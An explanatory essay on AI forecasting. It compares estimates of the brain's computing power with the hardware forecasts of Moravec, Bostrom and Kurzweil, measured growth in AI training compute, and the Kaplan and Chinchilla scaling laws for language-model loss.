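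Other groups chose smaller networks or more detailed neurons. In 2006 the Blue Brain Project, led by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, was using 8,000 processors of an IBM supercomputer to model about 10,000 neurons with realistic shapes and 100 million synapses. Another group modeled 22 million neurons with six compartments each, and took 99 minutes to simulate one second of activity. In 2007 researchers simulated 8 million very simple neurons at a tenth of real-time speed.

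In 2009 an IBM team led by Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, with more than a billion neurons. Markram publicly called the claim a hoax, because the simulated neurons were far simpler than real ones. The IBM team estimated that a human-scale version running at full speed would need more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Markram also gave a figure of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation, although in 2018 he estimated that simulating every molecule would take 4 × 10²⁹. The dispute was about what counts as simulating a brain, since a network can have as many neurons and synapses as a cat's cortex without doing anything a cat does.

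None of these networks behaved intelligently, and there was little reason to expect them to. As Sandberg and Bostrom explained in 2008, modellers drew the differences between neurons from random distributions rather than from scans of real brains. They also tended to choose the size of a network to fit the computer. Most runs covered only a few seconds of activity, which is too short for much thinking. The simulations are therefore weak evidence of how much computing a properly wired brain would need, but they do show that simulating enough neurons does not by itself produce intelligence.

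The roundworm *C. elegans* is a better test, because it has only 302 neurons and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even with the Hodgkin-Huxley model, simulating that many neurons takes about 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of what one modern chip can do. Yet in 2020 Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm simulation, said that no model captured even half of the worm's behaviour. The map shows which neurons connect but not everything about how they affect each other, so better measurements would help far more than a faster computer. Few people are trying to obtain them, since fewer than 500 worldwide work on brain emulation, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025).

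Measuring a brain may not be enough to understand it. In 2017 Jonas and Kording applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple processor from the 1970s. Although they could observe every part of it as closely as they liked, they found interesting patterns but not how the chip processes information.

### Running a mind and finding one

If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to run a human-level mind, the hardware has existed since 2008, when the Roadrunner supercomputer at Los Alamos passed that speed. By 2020, ten V100 chips costing about $100,000 could match that speed at their peak, but nobody had a program that would turn them into a human-level AI. Carlsmith's central estimate may be too low, but a simpler explanation is that running a human-level mind takes much less computing than finding a program that produces one.

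An untrained language model does as many operations per word as it will after training, but it writes gibberish. Training can take far more computation than a single use of the trained model. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

R is a total, so to compare a brain with it, we have to multiply the brain's speed by time. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain would do about 10²⁴ operations in its first thirty years, but this leaves out whatever evolution built into it before birth. A machine may also need much more experience than a person to learn the same thing, as AlphaGo Zero did when it played about five million games against itself. But a developer can train a model once and copy it, while each person has to learn everything individually. Moravec expected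 robot makers to do this by training programs on factory computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones in the robots.

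## The first forecasts and how they fared

To turn an estimate of the brain's computing power into a date, a forecaster also has to decide how fast computers will improve and how much somebody would pay for the machine. In 1998, for example, Moravec put the brain at 100 million MIPS. A personal computer of 1997 did a little over 100 MIPS, so it was about a million times too slow, or about twenty doublings behind. Computers had doubled in power every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. Twenty doublings from 1997 end in 2037, 2027 or 2017, depending on which of these rates continues. Moravec expected cheap machines with enough power in the 2020s.

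### Moravec's changing target

This was at least Moravec's fourth version of the forecast. He recalled in 2004 that in the early 1970s he had estimated that the brain did 10¹² operations per second and that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could match it in about ten years for a few billion dollars. In his 1976 essay, he lowered the estimated price to a million dollars in 1986. By the end of the decade he could see that no Apollo programme for AI was coming, so he assumed an effort like that put into weapons laboratories and allowed 20 years.

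For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10¹³ operations per second. He expected a supercomputer costing $10 million to have that much power before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 to have it by 2030. In 2004 he remembered the forecast as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. His 1998 estimate was ten times higher, at 100 million MIPS (10¹⁴ instructions per second), because he had changed how he scaled up from the retina to the whole brain.

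Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, while the hardware price he assumed fell from billions of dollars to $1,000. The change in price affects the forecast date more. Moravec thought nobody would use a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. Grace found his $1,000 threshold hard to understand. A machine that lasted three years and replaced a worker paid $50 an hour would be worth about $1 million, so someone should want to build it over a decade before Moravec's date.

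Moravec wrote in *Rise of the Robots* (1999) that a typical personal computer was a million times too weak and that closing the gap would take 30 or 40 years, which is twenty doublings at 18 months or two years each. In the updated version, Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), he put the gap at 10,000 times and the wait at 20 or 30 years. Grace correctly read this as a longer forecast than his 1998 one, but Moravec had already lengthened his forecast in 1999. The expected date hardly moved between the two versions of the article, and in both he predicted a robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

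### Bostrom's case

Bostrom did the same calculation for the world's fastest computers. The record in December 1997 was 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Moravec's 10¹⁴ was about six doublings away, and Bostrom's own upper figure of 10¹⁷ was about sixteen. Assuming that speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, he expected supercomputers to pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. He added that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about 2012.

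He expected the software to come from neuroscience. His "wild guess" was that by about 2012 researchers would understand learning in the brain well enough to build something that worked on the same principles. He presented all this as the case for believing that superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, would arrive within the first third of the century.

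Bostrom later added postscripts to the paper. In 2000 he thought the hardware was ahead of schedule, because IBM was planning a machine that would perform more than 10¹⁵ operations per second by about 2005. In October 2005 the record was 2.6 × 10¹⁴, above Moravec's figure, but he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In March 2008 he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that one could also make a case against. Overall, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent. This probability is more useful than the original paper's date, because it is hard to say what would count against a "case" with no probability attached.

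### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Kurzweil thought even steady doubling was too cautious an assumption. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he proposed a "law of accelerating returns", according to which technologies improve at an increasing rate because people use each generation of tools to make the next. When one technology reaches its limits, another takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes.

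In his model, the power of computers for a given cost, V, is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build them, W, so V = c₁W. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to both V and the money spent on computing, N, so dW/dt = c₂NV. If N is constant, V grows exponentially at the rate c₁c₂N. If N also grows exponentially, so does that rate, and V grows as an exponential of an exponential.

The equations assume that knowledge never gets harder to find and that knowing twice as much always makes computers twice as good. The neuroscientist David Linden objected to a similar step in Kurzweil's account of the brain, arguing that data may grow exponentially while insight grows only linearly. Measured computing speed doesn't support the law either. It doubled about every 13 months between the end of 1997 and 2008 and about every 17 months between 2008 and 2022, so growth slowed when, under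 the law, it should have sped up.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected a supercomputer to reach this speed by 2010 and a $1,000 computer to do so by around 2020. He predicted that brain scanning would yield a working model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He set 2045 as the date of the singularity, when machine intelligence would transform human abilities beyond recognition. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept both 2029 and 2045.

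### Grading the hardware

Blue Gene/L, at Lawrence Livermore, passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005, and Roadrunner passed 10¹⁵ in 2008. Japan's K computer reached 10¹⁶ in 2011. At Oak Ridge, Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018 and Frontier passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. These are speeds on the standard supercomputer test, which involves solving a large set of linear equations.

The fastest hardware available for about $1,000 in the 2020s was a graphics card. Nvidia's RTX 3080 cost $699 in 2020 and had a peak speed of 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which equals Grace's conversion of Moravec's estimate for the brain. The RTX 5080 cost $999 in 2025 and reached 5.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

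| Forecast | Brain, operations per second | Machine | Expected | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | 10¹² | $1 million | 1986 | about 2001 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million | before 2010 | by 2004 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | 2020s | 2020, for speed only |
| Bostrom, low | 10¹⁴ | fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, high | 10¹⁷ | fastest supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |
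| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | supercomputer | by 2010 | 2011 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | around 2020 | not by 2025 |

The 1976 forecast failed badly. In 1990, four years after the deadline, one MIPS still cost $1,000 in a cheap personal computer, so a million dollars bought about a thousandth of the power Moravec had wanted. The date of 2001 in the table is a rough estimate from the price of a 1999 laptop, which ran at 500 MIPS and cost $1,600. Moravec's 1988 forecast did much better. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations per second.

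Moravec's 1998 forecast was right about speed, but he expected a general-purpose computer, whereas a graphics card gets its speed from doing the same operation on many numbers at once. Dan Clemmensen, an engineer who took part in the same exchange as Hanson, had objected that the human-level machine might well rely on specialised hardware. Moravec also thought that a brain needed 100 million megabytes of memory, while the RTX 5080 has 16,000, about a six-thousandth of that.

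Kurzweil's $1,000 forecast was too high by a factor of a few hundred. Nvidia quotes 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for the 2025 card using the shortest numbers it can handle, and even that is less than a fifth of what he expected for 2020. He and Moravec were forecasting the same machines, and Moravec did better mainly because his estimate of the brain's computing power was lower. The price of a graphics card can't show which estimate of the brain was right.

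### What AI could do at those dates

When Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's estimate in 2005, the most impressive robots were the driverless cars that completed a 132-mile desert course that October. By the time Roadrunner passed 10¹⁵, such cars had also driven for half a day in urban traffic. In 2018 the best game-playing program could learn chess by playing against itself, but language models still struggled to write a coherent page. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, six months after Frontier passed 10¹⁸. It could discuss almost any subject, though it made many mistakes, and by the mid-2020s its successors could write working programs and solve difficult mathematical problems.

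Capable general systems therefore appeared about 17 years after the fastest computers passed 10¹⁴ operations per second, and in the same year that those computers passed 10¹⁸. The coincidence in timing is weak evidence that 10¹⁸ is the correct figure for the brain, because the models didn't run on Frontier, and the estimates spanned so many orders of magnitude that one of them was bound to fall near the right year.

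Moravec's predictions about robots are easier to check because some of their dates have passed. In both versions of his article, he expected that by 2010 there would be robots as big as people, with minds like a lizard's, that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. He estimated in 1999 that this would take 5,000 MIPS, and raised the figure to 20,000 in 2008. A few desktop computers already reached 50,000 MIPS in 2008, but robots like these had not appeared by 2010. The common household robot of the time was the Roomba, which Moravec himself noted moved at random and got trapped in clutter.

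He had also raised his figure for a guppy from 1,000 MIPS to 10,000. He had expected a mind of this size to be enough to guide a robot reliably through unfamiliar surroundings. The new figure was closer to his own conversion, which gives about 7,000 MIPS for a 0.1-gram brain. But computers had reached 1,000 MIPS, and the robot he had promised at that level had not appeared.

The abilities also came in a different order than Moravec expected. He thought robots would retrace animal evolution, from lizard to mouse to monkey, and acquire abstract reasoning only at the human stage, with 100 million MIPS. Language models could converse and reason about abstract subjects before any robot could reliably do a household's chores. Moravec had been partly right about the order in 1998, when he compared advancing computers to a flood. He put chess and theorem proving in the foothills, which the water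 would reach early, and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. But he also expected social interaction to come late.

Kurzweil's and Moravec's dates for human-level intelligence, 2029 and 2040, are still in the future, so neither forecast has failed. The progress of language models makes both dates seem much more plausible than they did in 2010, when supercomputers had reached the forecast computing power but general AI seemed no closer.

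### The forecasters' explanation

The forecasters usually explain this delay by saying that AI researchers had to work on cheap machines and that software lagged behind hardware. They gave the first reason in advance, at least for the years after 1998. Moravec wrote that year that supercomputers would be more than powerful enough within a decade, but that people would use them for physics and mathematics. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years before researchers working on general AI had such machines. That implies a date between 2014 and 2018, which fits well with the 5,000 specialised chips DeepMind used to train AlphaZero in 2017.

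In his 1976 essay, Moravec did not warn that AI programs would be stuck at 1 MIPS until 1990. He described the stall only after it was over, and Bostrom then used it to argue that AI "couldn't possibly have succeeded" in the 1970s, so its failure was no evidence about the future. This argument has some merit, since the money for a large machine never came. But a lack of funding for AI doesn't explain why computing itself was a thousand times too expensive in 1990.

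The warning about software also came beforehand, but from McCarthy, who replied to Moravec in May 1976 that he doubted the field's existing ideas were adequate. Moravec argued in 1998 that AI improves as fast as researchers get better hardware, which leaves little room for a long lag between the hardware and the AI. Kurzweil allowed nineteen years between the supercomputer and a machine passing the Turing test.

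Bostrom's guess for the software was 2012. That year a neural network won the main competition in labelling photographs and started the boom in such networks. Its designers had trained it by backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's errors to adjust its parameters. Bostrom had written that this method "doesn't scale well" beyond a few thousand neurons, and he expected progress to come from studying the brain. Kurzweil also expected researchers to need the brain as a model. Both underestimated what researchers could do with a known method, far more computing and many examples.

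The computing power needed for training explains part of the delay better than the availability of cheap machines does. Moravec expected the factory computers that trained his robots to be 1,000 times as powerful as the robots themselves. For his human-level machine, that means 10¹⁷ instructions per second, which the fastest supercomputers reached around 2018. He was right that training would need more computing power, but he didn't account for it in his forecast dates.

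Grace pointed out in 2015 that if people could be sure computers had passed the brain's level and nothing had happened, they could rule out the view that hardware matters overwhelmingly more than software. But it is hard to be sure, and Anders Sandberg had already commented in 1998 that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too low. The uneventful years after 2005 therefore count against the combination of two claims, that 10¹⁴ operations per second are enough and that intelligence soon follows once somebody has them. A defender can give up the first claim and keep the second by forecasting a later date.

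### Armstrong and Sotala's study

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked at 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some from the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. That range is suspiciously convenient for predictors, because it is near enough to seem important but far enough away that they won't soon be proved wrong. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for another common suspicion, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives.

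Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. Katja Grace later found that this result came from a spreadsheet error, and they agreed. They had mistaken a column about how people made their predictions for one about who was an expert. Correcting the error removes their evidence that experts know no more than amateurs, but it doesn't show that experts are reliable.

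Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between grind and insight. Grind is work that gets done if enough people and money go into it, such as making smaller transistors. Past trends are a reasonable guide to grind, but nobody can schedule an insight. Armstrong and Sotala complained that many predictors go straight from Moore's law to AI without explaining how computing power will produce intelligence. The record of Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil fits this criticism. After 1976, most of the dates they forecast for hardware were right to within a few years, but the first robots that Moravec expected this hardware to make possible did not appear on time.

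Moravec and Kurzweil escape the study's main suspicion because they stopped moving their dates later. Since 1999, Moravec has predicted human-level robots by 2040, and Kurzweil has kept to 2029. Fixed dates make their forecasts easier to check than a prediction that is always twenty years away, but the forecasts could still be wrong.

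## How fast computing resources have grown

The early forecasters extrapolated the speed of the best supercomputer, or of a computer at a fixed price. The developers of language models instead increased the total number of operations in a single training run. That number has grown far faster than chips have improved, because developers also spent more on each run and ran it for longer. "The growth of computing power" can refer to any of at least six quantities, which have grown by factors of about 1.4 to 5 per year.

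### Six growth rates

Moore's law describes transistor density, the number of transistors on a given area of chip. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) note in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that people often simplify it to mean that computing performance doubles every two years. Buyers care more about price-performance, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* tracks as the computing speed that the average dollar spent on AI chips buys, adjusted for inflation. This measure rises in jumps. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

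The TOP500 list ranks scientific supercomputers by their speed on a standard test that uses 64-bit numbers. AI training can use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, which chips process much faster. Summit passed 10¹⁷ operations per second on this test in 2018, but its 27,648 V100 chips have a combined 16-bit peak of 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than twenty times its test result. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) separately lists about 500 AI supercomputers and compares their 16-bit speeds.

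The total supply of AI chips can grow at a different rate from the speed of any one machine. Epoch AI measures this supply in H100-equivalents, counting each chip by its speed relative to Nvidia's H100. The H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is also Carlsmith's central figure for a human brain. Unlike these measures, training compute is a total amount of computation, so a developer can increase it by running the same machine for longer.

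| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | since the 1970s | 1.41 times | 24 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar | since 2023 | 1.49 times | 21 months |
| Fastest scientific supercomputer | 1997 to 2022 | about 1.7 times | 15 months |
| Ten leading AI supercomputers | 2019 to 2025 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| AI computing power sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
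| Training compute of leading language models | since 2020 | 5 times | 5 months |

The figure for scientific supercomputers is an average over the whole period, and the records rose faster before 2008 than afterwards. Pilz and colleagues cite a lower rate of 1.45 times a year for 1994 to 2023. That is hard to reconcile with the records, because at that rate the top speed would have risen about 9,000-fold between 1997 and 2022, but it rose about 700,000-fold.

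### Money, chips and time

A training run's compute equals the money spent on hardware, times the FLOP/s each dollar buys, times the length of the run in seconds, times the fraction of peak speed the chips actually reach. That fraction has changed little, so the yearly growth factors for the other three multiply:

growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × growth in run length

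Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses growth factors of about 3 for spending, 1.3 for price-performance and 1.13 for run length in its median projection to 2030. Their product is 4.4, close to Epoch AI's total of 4.6. Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of their product, which gives 74 per cent for spending, 18 per cent for price-performance and 8 per cent for run length.

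Run length mattered more in the recent past. According to Epoch AI, the training time of leading language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and price-performance grows by 1.35 times a year. If total compute grew fivefold a year, spending on hardware must have grown by 5 / (1.4 × 1.35), or about 2.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, spending then accounts for 60 per cent of the growth in compute, and run length and price-performance for about 20 per cent each.

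Some accounts use the cost of a training run instead of the price of the hardware. Epoch AI finds that this cost has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. Multiplying that by 1.49, the annual improvement in price-performance, gives 5.2, close to the measured fivefold annual growth in training compute. Multiplying by run length as well would double-count it, because using the same chips for twice as long already costs about twice as much.

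OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and xAI's Grok 4 took about 1,700 times as much in 2025. If price-performance grew 1.35 times a year, the same money would have bought less than five times as much computation after those five years. A developer who kept to GPT-3's budget and schedule could therefore have afforded roughly 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025, less than a three-hundredth of what Grok 4 used.

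One can also split the growth into physical parts. For leading models since 2018, Epoch AI finds that the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the speed of each chip by 1.41 and training time by 1.53. These factors multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.17 measured directly, because many records lack one of the three numbers. Chip speed differs from price-performance because faster chips usually cost more.

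### OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase

The best-known measurement of training compute is *AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI. They estimated the compute used to train 15 well-known systems. The amount used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, growing 300,000-fold from AlexNet, the network that won the photograph-labelling competition in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Moore's law would have produced about a sixfold increase in the same time.

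They attributed most of this growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Before 2012, few people trained networks on graphics chips. Until 2014, most results used one to eight of these chips, and by 2016 the largest used up to a hundred. New methods and Google's specialised chips then allowed much larger runs.

Much of this growth looks like researchers catching up with existing hardware. They had been running small experiments, so they could expand quickly until they were using the far more powerful machines already available. Epoch AI later suggested that the end of this catch-up might explain why growth slowed around 2018, since runs beyond about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters, but it was not confident in the explanation.

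The cost would have ended the trend soon anyway. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing 11.5-fold a year. If price-performance improved 1.35-fold a year and runs stayed the same length, spending on hardware had to grow about 8.5-fold a year. OpenAI believed the largest runs in 2018 used hardware worth a few million dollars. Starting from $5 million, spending growing at that rate would reach $1 trillion, OpenAI's figure for the world's yearly hardware budget, in under six years.

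Amodei and Hernandez expected cost to limit the growth eventually, but they thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term. For the largest training runs, the trend had already stopped. GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, used about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, according to an analysis by Lyzhov (2021) that Sevilla and colleagues cite. If the trend had continued, it would have used about 550 times as much.

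AlphaGo Zero was also an unusual place to end the series, because most of its compute went into playing games to generate training data. Epoch AI found that AlphaGo Zero and a related program, AlphaGo Master, are enough to distort the trend, making growth before 2018 look faster and growth afterwards look slower.

In 2019 OpenAI added older systems to its analysis and found that training compute had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, with little sign of AI's booms and busts. This fits poorly with Moravec's claim that AI programs had only about 1 MIPS to run on between 1960 and 1990. Doubling every two years for thirty years multiplies compute by more than 30,000, and researchers could hardly have achieved that just by running the same machines longer. However, the estimates for older systems are accurate only to about a factor of ten. They also cover headline results, and the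 researchers who produced those may have had better computers than their colleagues, which relates to Hanson's point about whose computer mattered.

### The three eras

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems, about eight times as many as OpenAI's original study, and divided the history into three eras.

| Period | Systems in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
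| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21 months | 1.5 times |
| 2010 to 2022, ordinary systems | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Late 2015 to 2022, large systems | 16 | 9.9 months | 2.3 times |

The large systems began with AlphaGo and came from big companies. Their computing use started about a hundred times above the trend for other systems and then grew more slowly. This explains why earlier studies disagreed so much. OpenAI drew a single line from ordinary systems in 2012 to large ones in 2017, so its slope included the jump between the two groups. Lyzhov started after the jump and found a doubling time of more than two years.

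The distinction between ordinary and large systems is less well supported than the acceleration around 2010. Sevilla and colleagues first decided by intuition which systems were large, then found a statistical threshold that matched their choice. They acknowledged that other interpretations were possible and that the large systems' slower growth might be noise.

In 2024 the same team, working as Epoch AI, repeated the analysis with three times as much data and a simpler definition of a frontier model, as one whose training run was among the ten largest when it came out. Without the two AlphaGo outliers, the compute used to train these models grew by about 4.2 times a year after 2018, compared with 5.3 times a year from 2010 to 2024. The compute for language models grew faster at first, by 9.5 times a year from 2017, partly because they started small. After they caught up with the largest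 systems of other kinds in 2020, growth slowed to about five times a year. Epoch AI recommended 4 to 5 times a year as the best summary.

The team tested this range by starting from GPT-3 in May 2020. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year would put the largest run by December 2023 at between 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Google released Gemini Ultra that month, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The team had used Gemini Ultra and its contemporaries to find the growth rate, so this wasn't a real forecast. Data from before GPT-3 supported growth rates from about 3 to 7 times a year, which give a range of 1.4 × 10²⁵ to 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This range includes that estimate but spans a factor of twenty.

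### The machines and the supply of chips

The supercomputers used to train AI have grown more slowly than the training runs themselves. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the ten leading AI supercomputers grew by 2.5 times a year between 2019 and early 2025. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by about 1.6 times a year. Power consumption doubled every year, and hardware cost grew by 1.9 times a year. In March 2025 the largest machine, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 American households use.

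The computing power used in training runs grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, compared with 2.5 for the machines themselves, for three reasons. Companies carry out almost all of the largest training runs, and the power of their machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for those of governments and universities. Shorter number formats raised the companies' rate to 3.0, because a chip can do more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones. Runs also became 1.4 times longer each year, which brings the yearly growth to a factor of 4.2 (3.0 × 1.4).

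The measured growth rate of AI supercomputers depends on the starting date. Summit, the largest in 2019, was far above the later trend, as were several others built in 2017 and 2018. From Summit to Colossus, record performance rose 57-fold in a little over six years, or 1.9 times a year. Pilz and colleagues couldn't tell whether the early machines were exceptional or their data for those years had gaps. Their list covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though it includes about half of the machines behind the 25 largest training runs.

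In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about sixfold in 2023, from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to about 530,000 in the last quarter of 2023, mostly because Nvidia increased production of the H100. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

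The factor of 2.5 applies to sales of new chips, not to the total in use. After a surge in sales, the total grows faster than sales for a while because the old chips are few compared with the new ones. Suppose yearly sales go from 1 unit to 6 in a surge, then to 15 and 37.5. If 1.7 units were in use before the surge, the total rises to 7.7, 22.7 and 60.2, growing 4.5-fold, 2.9-fold and 2.7-fold. Epoch AI's figures for the world total follow a similar pattern. The total grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022 and roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports, in a finding from November 2026, that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

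Higher spending also accounts for most of this growth. The large cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year, a factor of 1.7, which multiplied by the annual price-performance gain of 1.49 gives growth of about 2.5 times a year. Leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the total supply because they have taken a larger share of it, which cannot continue indefinitely.

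### Estimating what developers don't disclose

If a paper describes a model fully, outsiders can estimate its training compute in two ways and compare the results. AlexNet was trained for five or six days on two graphics cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. OpenAI assumed the cards ran at a third of that speed and calculated about 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The other way is to count the operations. The network processed 1.2 million images 90 times, and each image took 0.75 billion multiplications, each paired with an addition. Multiplying the total by two to include the additions and by three to account for learning gives 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

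Companies stopped publishing these details for their best models, so estimates now often start from the hardware. xAI's Colossus had a peak speed of about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in early 2025. Running for 100 days at 40 per cent of that speed, it would do 6.9 × 10²⁶ operations, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. But outsiders often have to guess how many chips a company used and for how long, and halving either number would halve the total.

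A company's total computing power can be easier to estimate than the compute behind one model. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these figures to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the power needs of the chips OpenAI probably had. That is roughly fourfold growth each year. OpenAI's reported spending of $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 is consistent with these estimates. If its capacity grew steadily during the year, it paid about $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, which is a plausible rental price.

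However, the compute used for a single training run doesn't always rise with a company's total. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, even though the company's total compute was growing fourfold a year. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the further training given to a model after it has learned to predict text, and had applied it to a smaller model.

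The record is also thin for recent models, where forecasters need it most. Epoch AI has had little data on closed models since early 2025, and the leading closed models of 2026 have no published estimates of training compute. The largest training run with a published estimate is still Grok 4's, from July 2025. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by October 2026, but nobody outside the companies can check whether it did.

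## What more computing power buys

Developers keep paying for larger training runs because a language model's error, called the loss, falls predictably as its training compute grows. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, averaged over a large amount of text. A lower loss means better predictions, but it is far harder to forecast how much more useful the model will become.

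### The Chinchilla formula

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted their losses with this one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can be certain what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little training text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Training compute is about 6ND, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must train a larger model on less text.

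The table starts from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under its assumption that parameters and training tokens grow in equal proportion, ten times the compute multiplies each by √10, or about 3.2.

| Training compute, FLOP | Parameters | Tokens | A/N^a | B/D^b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0835 | 0.1632 | 1.9367 |
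| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.0564 | 0.1182 | 1.8646 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.0382 | 0.0856 | 1.8138 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 3.7 per cent, and a hundred times lowers it by 6.3 per cent. The probability the model typically gives the right token (the geometric mean) rises from 14.4 per cent to 15.5 per cent and then to 16.3 per cent. An ideal predictor would reach 18.5 per cent. The gains look small because most of the loss is E, which more compute cannot reduce. The part above E shrinks by 29 per cent with each tenfold increase, so a hundredfold increase halves it.

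The constants are less certain than their stated precision implies. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to repeat the fit on partly reconstructed data and got significantly different values for E and the exponent b. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating any such law as a local empirical model, because the slope can differ between ranges of model size and data.

### What Hoffmann corrected

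Predicting loss this way had become popular two years earlier. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found smooth trends over more than seven orders of magnitude. A model's shape hardly mattered, since changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few per cent. With the best use of compute, the loss was proportional to C^(−0.05), so ten times the compute lowered it by 11 per cent.

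Kaplan and colleagues believed that most extra compute should go into bigger models. Their exponents implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion, but all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

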